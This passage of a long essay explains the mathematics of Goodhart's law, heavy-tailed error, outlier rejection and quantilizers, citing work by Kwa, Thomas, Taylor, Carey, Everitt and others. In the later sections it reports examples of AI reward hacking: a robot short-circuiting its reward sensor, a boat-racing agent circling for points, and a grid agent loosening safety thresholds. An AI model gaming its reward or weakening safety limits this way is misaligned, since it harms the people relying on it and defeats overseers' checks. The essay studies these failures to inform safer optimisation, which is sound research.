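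The problem is easy if the programme's director knows which trials are noisy. The director can then estimate an intervention's true value as half its score if the trial was quiet and a tenth if it was noisy. As with the foundation's projects, the top scorer of 1,000 has an expected true value of 2.29 if the trials are quiet and 1.03 if they are noisy. Ranking interventions by raw score would fill the top ten with noisy trials, although nearly all the best bets are interventions with quiet ones. Neyman adds that even if the interventions with noisy trials were better on average by a standard deviation, the top-scoring intervention with a quiet trial would probably still be better than the top-scoring one with a noisy trial.

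Now take away the labels, so that the chooser sees only the scores. She can still work out r, the probability that a trial with score u was quiet, and then

m(u) = r · 0.5u + (1 − r) · 0.1u.

The factor in front of u is about 0.38 at a score of 0 and drops towards a tenth as u grows. Between scores of about 2.6 and 4.5 it drops faster than u rises, so m falls from 0.64 to 0.52. Nearly every trial scoring above 4.5 is a noisy one, so the factor settles at a tenth and m rises again, returning to 0.64 only at a score of about 6.4. A chooser whose few candidates all score between 2.6 and 4.5 should prefer the lowest-scoring one. When she can choose from all 2,000 interventions, the top score is around 10 and argmax is still right, though it yields only about 1.0, less than half of what she could get by knowing the noise sizes.

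The rise at the end depends on the assumption that no trial is noisier than 3. Neyman's more realistic version lets the noise size vary from trial to trial, with a lognormal distribution. The median size is 2, and about two thirds of the trials have sizes between 1 and 4. Now m peaks at 0.57, for a score of 2.8, and then only falls. It is about 0.34 at a score of 10 and about 0.22 at a score of 20. A random draw from the top 10% of interventions by score yields 0.46 on average and one from the top 1% yields 0.29, while the best of 1,000 yields about 0.2. The chooser can't conclude from any score that an intervention is among the top quarter. Neyman remarks that if she tried four at random, one of them would probably be better than the most promising one on paper.

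The lognormal distribution here describes the chooser's uncertainty about the size of the noise. Each trial's error is still Gaussian, but once she averages over the possible sizes, the error she faces is heavy-tailed, because a huge score is far more likely to come from an unusually noisy trial than from an ordinary trial with extreme luck. A Cauchy error is likewise a Gaussian error whose size is unknown and occasionally enormous, since dividing one standard Gaussian by the absolute value of another, independent one gives a Cauchy variable. The botched trials at the start of this section are a simpler example, with only two sizes of noise.

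All of these calculations assume that true value is light-tailed. But some kinds of intervention are probably hundreds of times better than others, and in that case a very high score may well be real. In a comment on Neyman's post, Fabien Roger ran a short simulation of several combinations of tails and found that the top scores were untrustworthy when the noise had the fatter tail and trustworthy when true value did. Cunningham thinks the effects companies measure in online experiments are heavy-tailed and sampling noise is close to Gaussian, which would favour trusting large results. But he adds that experiments also suffer from implementation mistakes, whose tail is heavier still. A measured gain of 2% with a margin of 1% is then persuasive, while a gain of 50% with the same margin probably means someone set up the experiment wrongly.

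### Sixty years of outlier rejection

Bayesian statisticians knew this behaviour as outlier rejection long before anyone applied it to choosing by a proxy. They were concerned with estimating a quantity when an observation falls very far from their prior belief about it. Under Gaussian assumptions, the estimate is always a compromise between the two, so one mistyped data point can move it arbitrarily far.

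According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how Bayesian reasoning can naturally reject outliers, without a separate rule for discarding data. As an outlier moves further from the other observations, its influence shrinks towards nothing. Dawid (1973) gave conditions on the prior and the error under which the posterior expectation returns to the prior expectation as the observation grows. The Cauchy example shows this return, with m rising to 72.4% and then falling back to 50%, the chooser's belief before she saw any score. O'Hagan (1979) generalized Dawid's work and introduced the idea of outlier-proneness.

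O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of research in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*. They describe a conflict between sources of information that suggest quite different values, which heavy-tailed models resolve by rejecting one of the sources. The proofs range from a single observation of a single quantity to models with many unknowns, but O'Hagan and Pericchi say that they do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026) later studied the question for regressions on count data in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*.

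These statisticians value outlier rejection because it protects an estimate from a bad observation. It also protects someone choosing among candidates, provided they rank the candidates by m(u). If they instead take the highest raw score in a large pool, they pick the observation that a statistician with the same beliefs would disregard.

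## What decides the outcome when selection becomes extremely strong?

A foundation can select projects as hard as it likes if its proxy's errors are Gaussian, but if they are Cauchy, the highest-scoring of 1,000 projects is roughly a random pick. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) asked which error distributions lead to each result as selection grows without limit. They proved a theorem for each case in a sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and both reappear as Theorems 5 and 6 in the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues.

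The results concern a chooser that keeps every candidate scoring at least t and picks one of them at random, with t then raised. At each t this is a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of the base distribution that scores t or more. The results also cover argmax. If the runner-up among n candidates scores t, the winner is a random draw from the part of the base distribution above t. The runner-up's score rises as n grows, so the expected true value under argmax approaches the same limit as E[V | U ≥ t].

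### The advantage of one extra point of value

Suppose one candidate has a true value of 0 and another has a true value of 1. To reach a cutoff of t, the first needs an error of at least t, while the second needs an error of at least t − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to reach the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Power-law error (1/x³) |
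|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

The advantage grows with the cutoff under Gaussian error and fades away under power-law error. The exponential is the dividing line.

### Light-tailed error: value grows without limit

The light-tail theorem assumes that true value V and error X are independent and that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as in the Gaussian column. If V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity. The theorem makes no other assumptions about the distribution of V.

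The proof compares candidates worth less than some target, say 10, with candidates worth more than 11. The second group may be as rare as one candidate in a billion, but it exists because value has no upper bound. A candidate in the first group passes only if its error exceeds t − 10, while an error above t − 11 is enough for one in the second. As t rises, the ratio of the first probability to the second falls toward zero, so the first group's share of the passing candidates does too, however much it outnumbered the second. The average value of those that pass therefore eventually exceeds 10, and the same argument works for any other target.

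If the error is standard Gaussian and the second group makes up one in a billion candidates, at least as many candidates pass from the second group as from the first once the cutoff reaches about 31. Hardly any candidate scores that high, but the theorem concerns only the limit as the cutoff rises.

The condition is slightly stronger than requiring the error's tail to fall faster than every exponential. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that if the tail falls in jumps, the limit may not exist. Suppose the error can only be 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, with probabilities proportional to e^(−x^1.5), and value is standard Gaussian. As the cutoff rises from 1,000, the candidates who pass at first mostly have an error of 1,000 and an increasingly high value. Above about 2,400, those who pass are more likely to have an error of 10,000 and an ordinary value, so their average value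 drops from about 1,400 to roughly zero. The same rise and drop repeats at every jump.

### Heavy-tailed error: back to the average

The heavy-tail theorem has three conditions besides independence:

- True value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, so that for two independent errors the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that one of them does. A huge sum then nearly always comes from one huge error. Power laws and the lognormal qualify, as do tails like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.
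- The error's tail is heavier than value's by more than a linear factor. For some power p above 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average of the base distribution.

The proof divides the candidates that pass the cutoff into four groups by their true value. For example, if the cutoff is 1,000, values between −10 and 10 could count as ordinary. As the cutoff rises, this range widens, but much more slowly.

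Candidates in the first group have values below −10. They are rare and need an error above 1,010 to pass, so they hardly affect the average.

The second group, whose values are ordinary, determines the outcome. To pass the cutoff of 1,000, a candidate worth 10 needs an error above 990, and one worth −10 needs an error above 1,010. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, the first is only 6% likelier to pass than the second. Ordinary candidates therefore pass in nearly their original proportions, and their average value barely changes. If that probability fell as e⁻ˣ instead, the candidate worth 10 would be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to pass as the one worth −10.

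Candidates in the third group, with values between 10 and 990, need both a substantial value and a substantial error. When errors are subexponential, this combination is so much rarer than one enormous error that its rarity outweighs the candidates' values of up to 990.

The fourth group has values above 990 and needs almost no help from error to pass. Each of these candidates is worth about as much as the cutoff t, so the group's contribution to the average value becomes negligible only if its share of the passing candidates shrinks faster than 1/t. The theorem therefore requires a gap of more than a linear factor.

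Power laws show that the requirement does more than make the proof easier. For example, the error could follow 1/x³ while value follows a power law with a different exponent.

| Tail of true value | Average project | Project scoring 100 | As the score rises further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v² | 2 | 97 | Nearly the whole score is value |
| 1/v³ | 1.5 | 50 | Half the score is value |
| 1/v^3.5 | 1.4 | 12 | Value grows like the square root of the score |
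| 1/v⁴ | 1.33 | 2.7 | Value levels off at 2.67 |
| 1/v⁵ | 1.25 | 1.27 | Value returns to 1.25 |

In the third row the error's tail is heavier than value's, yet argmax is still the best rule in a large pool. About nine in ten of the projects scoring 100 or more are flukes of ordinary value, but the rest are worth well over 100 each, which makes up for the flukes. A foundation that judged argmax by how often the winner turned out well would abandon it and get less value on average. In the fourth row the gap is exactly linear, and the value from strong selection levels off at twice the average. Strong selection gains nothing only in the last row.

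El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same pairing using a different measure, the correlation between score and value among the candidates that pass. They conclude that the correlation turns negative whenever the error's power law has the heavier tail. But the constant in their formula makes the correlation negative only if the two exponents differ by more than 1. For smaller gaps the correlation stays positive, which agrees with the table.

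### Compromise or a single cause

Thomas and Kwa illustrate the contrast with a plot in which each candidate is a point, with error on one axis and true value on the other, and curves connect points of equal probability. All candidates with a given score lie on a diagonal line, and the most likely of them is at the point where that line touches the innermost curve it reaches.

When value and error are both standard Gaussian, the curves of equal density are circles, and the diagonal line of pairs with a given score touches the innermost one at an even split between value and error. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), the curves are four-pointed stars with sides that bend inwards, and the diagonal touches the innermost one at its tips. A score of 100 made entirely of error, or entirely of value, is then 63 times as likely as one made of 50 of each. For tails of the form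 e^(−x^c), the curves change from bulging outwards to bending inwards as c falls below 1. At c = 1 they are diamonds, and every split from all value to all error is equally likely.

With caved-in curves, a small difference between the two tails decides whether an extreme score is mostly error or mostly value. Suppose value has the same distribution as error but at half the scale, so the top 1% of values starts at half the level where the top 1% of errors starts. A score of 100 that is all error is then 63 times as likely as one that is all value. At a score of 10,000, the factor is about 10¹⁸. Extreme selection therefore favors error almost entirely, even though value is also heavy-tailed.

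### The regimes

Laplace error falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. Its density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale. A candidate with value v and a high score u has error u − v, and the density of that error contains the factor e^(v/b) whatever u is. If value is Gaussian with mean 0, multiplying its density by this factor gives another Gaussian with the same variance, centred on Var(V)/b. The average value therefore levels off at Var(V)/b as the score rises.

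If value and Laplace error both have variance 1, b is 0.71 and the plateau is at 1.41. Argmax yields 1.41 with either 1,000 or a million candidates. Under Gaussian error of the same variance, that increase in candidates would raise the yield from 2.29 to 3.44. Testing more projects does no harm under Laplace error, but past a few hundred it wastes money.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same plateau for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 with exponential error. Above a score of 1, the average value stays at 0.58 if the error averages 1 and at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a random draw.

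In the first of the two remaining regimes, value is subexponential and the error's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, so the heavy-tail theorem applies with value and error exchanged. The average error among those who pass returns to its ordinary level, and the rest of the score is value. In the second regime, value and error have the same distribution, so by symmetry m(u) = u/2 exactly, however heavy the tails. Argmax is then the best rule even under heavy-tailed error.

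| Error | True value | Average value under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Tail falls faster than any exponential | No upper bound | Grows without limit |
| Laplace with scale b | Gaussian | Levels off at Var(V)/b |
| Subexponential | Tail lighter by more than a linear factor | Returns to the average candidate's |
| Same distribution as value | Same distribution as error | Half the score |
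| Tail lighter by more than a linear factor | Subexponential | Nearly the whole score |

The fourth row leaves out a large risk that arises when the shared distribution is heavy-tailed. If value and error both follow the power law 1/x³, a project scoring 100 is worth 50 on average, but it is almost always worth either nearly 100 or an ordinary amount, with even odds. There is only about one chance in 500 that value and error each contributed at least 10. A foundation that cares about the average should take the top scorer, but one that needs a dependable result may not want to.

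The generalized normal distributions, with densities proportional to e^(−|x/s|^β), cover most of these regimes in one family. The shape parameter β is 2 for the Gaussian and 1 for the Laplace, and smaller values give heavier tails. In curves of m(u) computed with both standard deviations set to 1, expected value stays bounded only if the error's β is at most 1 and value's β is larger than the error's. When both conditions hold, the curve levels off if the error's β is exactly 1 and falls back to the average if it is below 1. When the error's β is above 1, the curve grows without limit, though sometimes slowly. For example, if value has β = 4 and the error is Gaussian, expected value grows like the cube root of the score, so a tenfold increase in the score only about doubles expected value.

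Thomas and Kwa consider sampling AI-written plans for alignment research and keeping the ones that human judges rate highest. If plan quality is light-tailed, extreme selection beats picking a plan at random only if the judges' errors are not heavy-tailed. If plan quality is heavy-tailed, it does so only if the errors are not much heavier-tailed than quality. Because nobody knows which kind of tail plan quality has, they recommend aiming for light-tailed errors.

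### How far away the limit is

A chooser can't use either theorem to predict what happens at 100 or 1,000 candidates. The light-tail theorem doesn't require log-concavity, so the average value may fall over some range before its final rise, as it does with Neyman's two sizes of noise. The final rise can also come too late to be useful. In the foundation's mixture of ordinary and botched trials, the theorem guarantees that expected value eventually recovers from its collapse. But a project would need a score of about 238 for its expected value to return to the earlier peak of 2.36, and the foundation would have to test more than 10¹²⁰ projects to see one.

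A fall in true value can come just as late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the density of value falls like 1/v⁷ and that of the error like 1/x^3.5, but the errors are typically small compared with the values. The heavy-tail theorem applies, so strong enough selection must eventually bring true value back to the average. Yet they find that stronger selection keeps helping until the chooser accepts only about the top 1 in 2²² candidates, or roughly one in four million. Argmax is therefore the right rule in this example for any pool the foundation could afford.

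Kwa and colleagues simulated the intermediate range, drawing value from a Gaussian or a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. They added independent error with a standard deviation of 1, so value accounted for four fifths of the score's variance. They then selected the highest-scoring of N samples, for N up to 65,536, and repeated each run 100 times. With Gaussian error, the winner's value rose steadily with N. With lognormal or t-distributed error (three or five degrees of freedom), it rose at first, then began to decline at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations of value and error distributions. In the sixth, both tails were fairly light for power laws, and the winner's value peaked only near the largest N. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail falls as slowly as 1/√x, the winner's value never rose significantly above zero.

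So a proxy can track value closely in everyday use and still start to mislead at pool sizes people actually use. For power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. That limit is about the top half of candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. The rule is cautious. If value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error density falls like 1/x^3.5, the best cutoff at a correlation of 0.99 is about the top 3.5%, rather than 14%. With Gaussian error, selection needs no limit at any positive correlation. Someone who knows the correlation but not the shape of the error therefore can't tell how hard to select.

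El-Mhamdi and Hoang also computed a case they could not solve analytically, with uniformly distributed value and lognormal error. The curve rose, fell, and rose again to a higher level than before, though they caution that the numerical results may be unreliable. The heavy-tail theorem covers this case because the lognormal is subexponential and value has an upper bound, so the average must eventually return to 0.5 as selection strengthens.

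### The word "catastrophic"

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that optimizing for the proxy ends up no better than not optimizing at all. One reader of the 2023 posts objected that a catastrophe should be much worse than average, not just a failure to gain anything. The reader worried that an AI company might even take the theorem as comforting proof that the worst case does no harm.

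The authors replied that they had considered this connotation and had not found a better name. They meant the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model that completely loses its skill at one task when it learns another, but does no worse than chance at the old task. They added that a theorem about outcomes worse than a random draw would have needed assumptions about how error depends on value. They also questioned whether a random draw is as harmless as the objection supposes. For a company that trains a language model and then tries to align it, a return to the average means a model no better aligned than the one it started with. For a far more capable system, a random choice of what to do with the world could itself be a disaster.

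The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it only compares the outcome with the base distribution. If the foundation's average project does a little good, the foundation loses what it spent on 1,000 trials by returning to the average. If the average project did serious harm, and the trials were meant to screen out the harmful ones, the word would fit that same result.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) classify the outcomes more finely in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Under "no Goodhart", stronger selection takes value to its maximum and the score stays informative among the candidates that pass. In the "benign" form, value still goes to its maximum, but the correlation between score and value among those candidates fades to zero. This happens when value and error are Gaussian. With unit variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all projects and only 0.30 within the top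 1% by score. In the "weak" form, value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the "strong" form it falls to its minimum.

Catastrophic Goodhart in Kwa and Thomas's sense is only "weak" on this scale, because value returns to the average, not the minimum. The earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang uses "strong" for any case where the correlation among top candidates turns negative, so the same combination of bounded value and power-law error is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one.

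## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and how much true value does it deliver?

When error is independent of true value, extreme selection at worst yields an average pick. But when error depends on true value, a score can favour candidates that are much worse than average. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and causes a crash, because its score does not account for crashes. Taylor designed the quantilizer to limit this danger, and its guarantee holds however the error depends on true value.

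### The 1/q bound

Let each candidate have a hidden cost, which is any quantity that is never negative and that the score leaves out. A q-quantilizer gives no candidate more than its base probability divided by q, so none becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. Multiplying each candidate's probability by its cost and adding up gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

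This is the whole proof. It doesn't require the chooser to know which candidates are costly, or how the costs relate to the scores.

Now suppose the score never understates true value. The error X is then never negative, so it can serve as the hidden cost. If k is the average error in the base distribution, then because V = U − X,

expected true value ≥ (average score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

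Shrinking q raises the average score, but it also raises k/q, which has no upper limit.

Best-of-n has a similar bound, because a candidate can win only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of winning, which implies the same limit. When no single candidate has a noticeable share of the base distribution, best-of-n multiplies a candidate's probability by n·q^(n−1), where q is its score quantile. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this factor to compare best-of-n with other rules. With ten draws, the top-scoring candidate becomes ten times likelier and the median candidate about 50 times less likely. Because no candidate becomes more than ten times likelier, best-of-10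 has the same limit on expected cost as a 0.1-quantilizer. The limit for argmax over 1,000 draws is 1,000 times the base distribution's expected cost.

### One harmful project in a thousand

Suppose the scores of the foundation's 1,000 projects are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and all but one are accurate. The project with the inaccurate score would do serious harm that the trial didn't measure, so its true value is 100 points below its score. The average hidden cost k is then 0.1. The foundation doesn't know which project is harmful, and in the worst case it is the one with the highest score.

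| Rule | Average score | Chance of picking the harmful project | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 7.5 | 1 in 500 | 7.3 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 9.5 | 1 in 100 | 8.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 9.95 | 1 in 10 | −0.05 |
| Argmax | 10 | Certain | −90 |

The last column equals the guaranteed value, so the bound can't be improved. If the harmful project were in the bottom half of the ranking, all three quantilizers would avoid it and argmax would yield 10. If every project instead had a hidden cost of 0.1, argmax would yield 9.9. The average cost is the same in all these cases, so a chooser who knows only that average can't tell them apart.

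The guarantee here is 10 − 5q − k/q, which is largest at q = √(k/5). With k = 0.1, the best q is 0.14 and the guaranteed value is 8.6. If the harmful project did 1,000 points of damage instead of 100, the best q would be 0.45 and the guaranteed value would be 5.5.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Suppose the foundation wants a rule that never raises the expected hidden cost above ten times its value under the base distribution, wherever the costs lie. The rule then can't make any project more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because that project might carry all the cost. The rule with the highest average score under this cap is the 0.1-quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring project as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

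Carey presents Taylor's corresponding result for true value. If 1/q is the largest factor by which a rule raises any candidate's probability, then there is a way to place hidden costs, averaging k under the base distribution, that leaves the rule with no more true value than the q-quantilizer guarantees. So for any k, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the lottery. The project ranked 50th scores about 9.5, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's average. If the foundation always funded that project and it was the harmful one, the true value would be −90.5, while the 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed an average of 8.5. Carey points out that the same problem affects rules that add a bonus for typical behaviour to the score and then take the single best candidate. If there is a continuum of candidates, the possible loss from these rules is unlimited.

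The foundation could also try to avoid suspiciously high scores by drawing lots among the projects ranked 11th to 100th. The average score falls to 9.45, and because only 90 projects are in the draw, each becomes 11 times likelier instead of 10. The guarantee drops to 8.3. Skipping the top ten makes sense only if the foundation has reason to think the highest scores are the most misleading, such as evidence that m falls there.

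### How the guarantee compares with random error

When the error is independent noise, the true value a quantilizer delivers approaches the same limit as argmax's as q shrinks. An intermediate q can beat argmax if the error is heavy-tailed, as q = 0.375 does under Cauchy error, but not if the error is log-concave.

The lottery adds nothing here, because a foundation that knows the distributions of value and error can compute m and fund the candidate with the highest m(u). Randomizing helps when the costs may be concentrated in the candidates a predictable rule would pick.

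Choosing q by the worst case can therefore sacrifice a lot of true value when the error is only noise. In the Gaussian example with unit variances, the hidden cost averages 0.4 in the base distribution if only overstatements count. The bound allows the 0.01-quantilizer an average overstatement of 40, but the actual average is about 1.9. Someone who knew only the base average of 0.4 would get the best guarantee from a q of about 0.4. That q guarantees an average true value of 0.37 and actually delivers 0.68, compared with 2.29 from argmax over 1,000 candidates.

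She would be giving up true value for protection against harm that independent error can't produce. That protection matters if strong optimization can find outcomes much worse than ordinary ones, a situation that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent that acts without information is useless but mostly harmless, because serious damage takes competence. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and a catastrophic blackout becomes possible.

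Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information about the designer's wishes the reward function may contain, some reward function within that limit does better than acting without information, provided it is optimized at some limited strength. The proof assumes only that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. But the theorem doesn't cover every reward function a designer might write, and it doesn't show how to find the right strength.

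### When to maximize, quantilize or imitate

Taylor's guarantee for true value assumes that the score never understates it. Carey drops this assumption. In Carey's set-up, true value is the score plus a hidden part (−X in the notation used here). The chooser knows that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution, which consists of human demonstrations of a task. Carey reasons that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. The best rule depends on how large the hidden part can be in either direction. The table uses the foundation's scores from 0 to 10, with k = 0.1.

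| Possible hidden part | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | 0.14-quantilizer | 8.6 |
| At most +1, no lower limit | 0.47-quantilizer | 6.3 |
| At least −2, no upper limit | Argmax | 8 |
| At least −20, no upper limit | Random draw | 4.9 |
| No limit either way | Random draw | 4.9 |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden costs in the average. If 999 projects are each worth one point more than their score, the remaining one can be worth 1,099 points less than its score and the average hidden part is still −0.1. The 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee then falls from 8.5 to −0.5. A larger q is better because it keeps more of the hidden benefits.

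If losses have a limit but benefits don't, however, argmax can guarantee more than a quantilizer. Every project the quantilizer might pick could then have the maximum loss, while large benefits on other projects keep the average up, so spreading the choice over several projects gives no protection. If the maximum loss is 2, the 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed only 7.5, while argmax is guaranteed 8. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of argmax and a random draw. In the foundation's case, argmax guarantees more than a random draw as long as the maximum loss is below 5.1.

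Any departure from the base distribution makes some project more likely and another less likely. If hidden costs and benefits have no limit, the project that became more likely could have an enormous hidden cost, which the other project's enormous hidden benefit balances in the base distribution. Only a random draw from the base distribution then has any guarantee. Carey calls this imitation because it copies the demonstrations.

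It isn't obvious which of these cases describes a real decision. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose half of all ordinary projects do 1,000 points of unmeasured good and half do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm. The good and harm cancel on average, but the harm counted alone averages 500 points per project. A 0.1-quantilizer might choose mostly harmful projects and lose the good ones that balanced them. The quantilizer's guarantee is useful for tasks where large hidden harms are possible, large hidden benefits are not, and actions drawn from the base distribution rarely do harm.

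### Rewards that are sometimes false

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues apply quantilization to agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal that is sometimes false. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

In their simplest case, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in any state it likes. At most a fraction f of the states give a false reward. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that for every δ at most a share δ of the states has a true reward below δ. At least a share 1 − δ then passes the threshold, and the chance of picking a false one is at most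 f/(1 − δ). The agent's average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This bound is largest at δ = 1 − √f, where it is (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is false, the agent should accept observed rewards above 0.968, and it gets at least 0.94. If one in 100 is false, it gets at least 0.81. Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can get almost nothing if it maximizes observed reward or uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate the true reward.

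They tested this on a small grid with one false tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and the empty tiles 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from an even draw among the five high-reward tiles. With only one goal tile, the same agent averaged 0.05, although an even draw between the two high-reward tiles would have given 0.45. The results varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picked the false tile usually stayed there.

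How much true value a quantilizer delivers depends on what its base distribution is spread over. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state whose high reward is false, and the remaining action leads to a state whose high reward is real. An agent that picks at random among high-scoring actions will nearly always reach the false state, while one that picks at random between the two states will reach the good one half the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore have their general agent choose among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. They describe that agent as a theoretical construction because it would need far too much data and computation to be practical.

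Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They expect that a quantilizer would have to give up only about 20% of the score to draw from a wide range of winning strategies. The loss is this small because the false high scores are close to the legitimate ones. If the false score were a hundred times higher, a quantilizer could still avoid it, provided few strategies in the base distribution reached it.

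### Setting q from tested candidates

To use the guarantee, the foundation needs a value for k. It can estimate one by carrying out some randomly drawn projects at full scale, comparing their true values with their scores, and calculating an upper limit on the average error for further projects from the same source (a generalization bound). It can then choose the q with the best guarantee, or keep its money if even that guarantee is worse than doing nothing.

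Suppose the foundation knows that scores are accurate except for the occasional harmful project, which loses 100 points. If it carries out n random projects and none is harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n are harmful. The table gives the resulting limits on k, with scores again spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Projects tested, none harmful | Upper limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
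|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.45 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 8.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 9.6 |

Making q ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tests. The calculation also requires knowing the largest possible harm. If a project could do unlimited harm, no number of harmless projects would put a limit on the average harm.

The chooser may know more than an average error. For example, she may have a probability distribution over each candidate's possible true values, and a test of how well those distributions predict the values of randomly drawn candidates. If prediction error is never negative, a rule that makes no candidate more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw can multiply the average error by at most 1/q. She can then look for the rule that does best in the worst case over all true values that remain plausible. That rule is often a quantilizer,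 but sometimes it leaves out the very top scorers because the predictions for them are too uncertain.

If the chooser can observe true value for some selected candidates, she can find the best selection strength directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for best-of-n and two randomized variants of it. Under its assumptions, expected true value has at most one peak as selection strengthens, and a numerical search finds the strength at which further selection stops helping. The method needs a one-time calibration against the true reward. The strength it finds is only an estimate, and it gives no protection against harms too rare to appear in the calibration data.

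### Rare successes and long plans

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm also limits its chance of success. Suppose only one ordinary proposal in a million would cure a certain disease. A 0.01-quantilizer makes no proposal more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it picks a cure with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, even if the score ranks cures perfectly. For an even chance, the foundation would need a q of 1 in 500,000, and the bound would then allow 500,000 times the base distribution's expected harm. A quantilizer is suited to tasks that an ordinary candidate sometimes does well. For a task that almost no ordinary candidate can do, the chooser needs a better base distribution, such as proposals from leading specialists, which would have its own expected harm.

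MIRI's summary describes this restriction as partly a benefit. A system that only had to reach a good enough result might build a maximizer and hand the task to it. If doing that is very unusual in the base distribution, it remains unlikely under a quantilizer.

Long plans create another problem, because choosing each step from its top 1% does not produce a top-1% plan. With 100 independent steps, this can make a particular plan up to 100^100, or 10^200, times likelier than it was in the base distribution. Keeping the factor for the whole plan at 100 would limit each step to a factor of 1.047, which means discarding only the worst 4.5% of options at each step.

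Even with two steps, quantilizing the whole sequence differs from quantilizing each step. Suppose a chooser picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum, with all pairs equally likely in the base distribution. If she draws a pair from the best eighth of all pairs, she scores 1.67 on average, and her expected hidden cost is at most 8 times that of the base distribution. If she draws each number from its own top eighth, she scores 1.875 on average, but the limit on her expected hidden cost rises to 64 times that of the base distribution.

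Quantilizing each step separately can lose the bound on harm, but only if the harm lies in a combination of steps. If each step has its own separate cost and the costs add up, choosing every step from its top 1% multiplies the expected total by at most 100. Suppose instead that a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, with even odds in the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as software. Quantilizing can make no single trade more than twice as likely as before, yet the right sequence of trades could write any program of that length. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing the whole plan at once restores the bound, but it requires a base distribution over complete plans and a way to draw from the best of them.

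## Can the proxy be corrected so that taking the maximum is right again?

A chooser who knows how value and error are distributed can rank candidates by m(u) instead of the raw score and take the maximum. To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler likewise advise ranking alternatives by their posterior means, the expected true values that Bayes' rule gives from the raw estimates (quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

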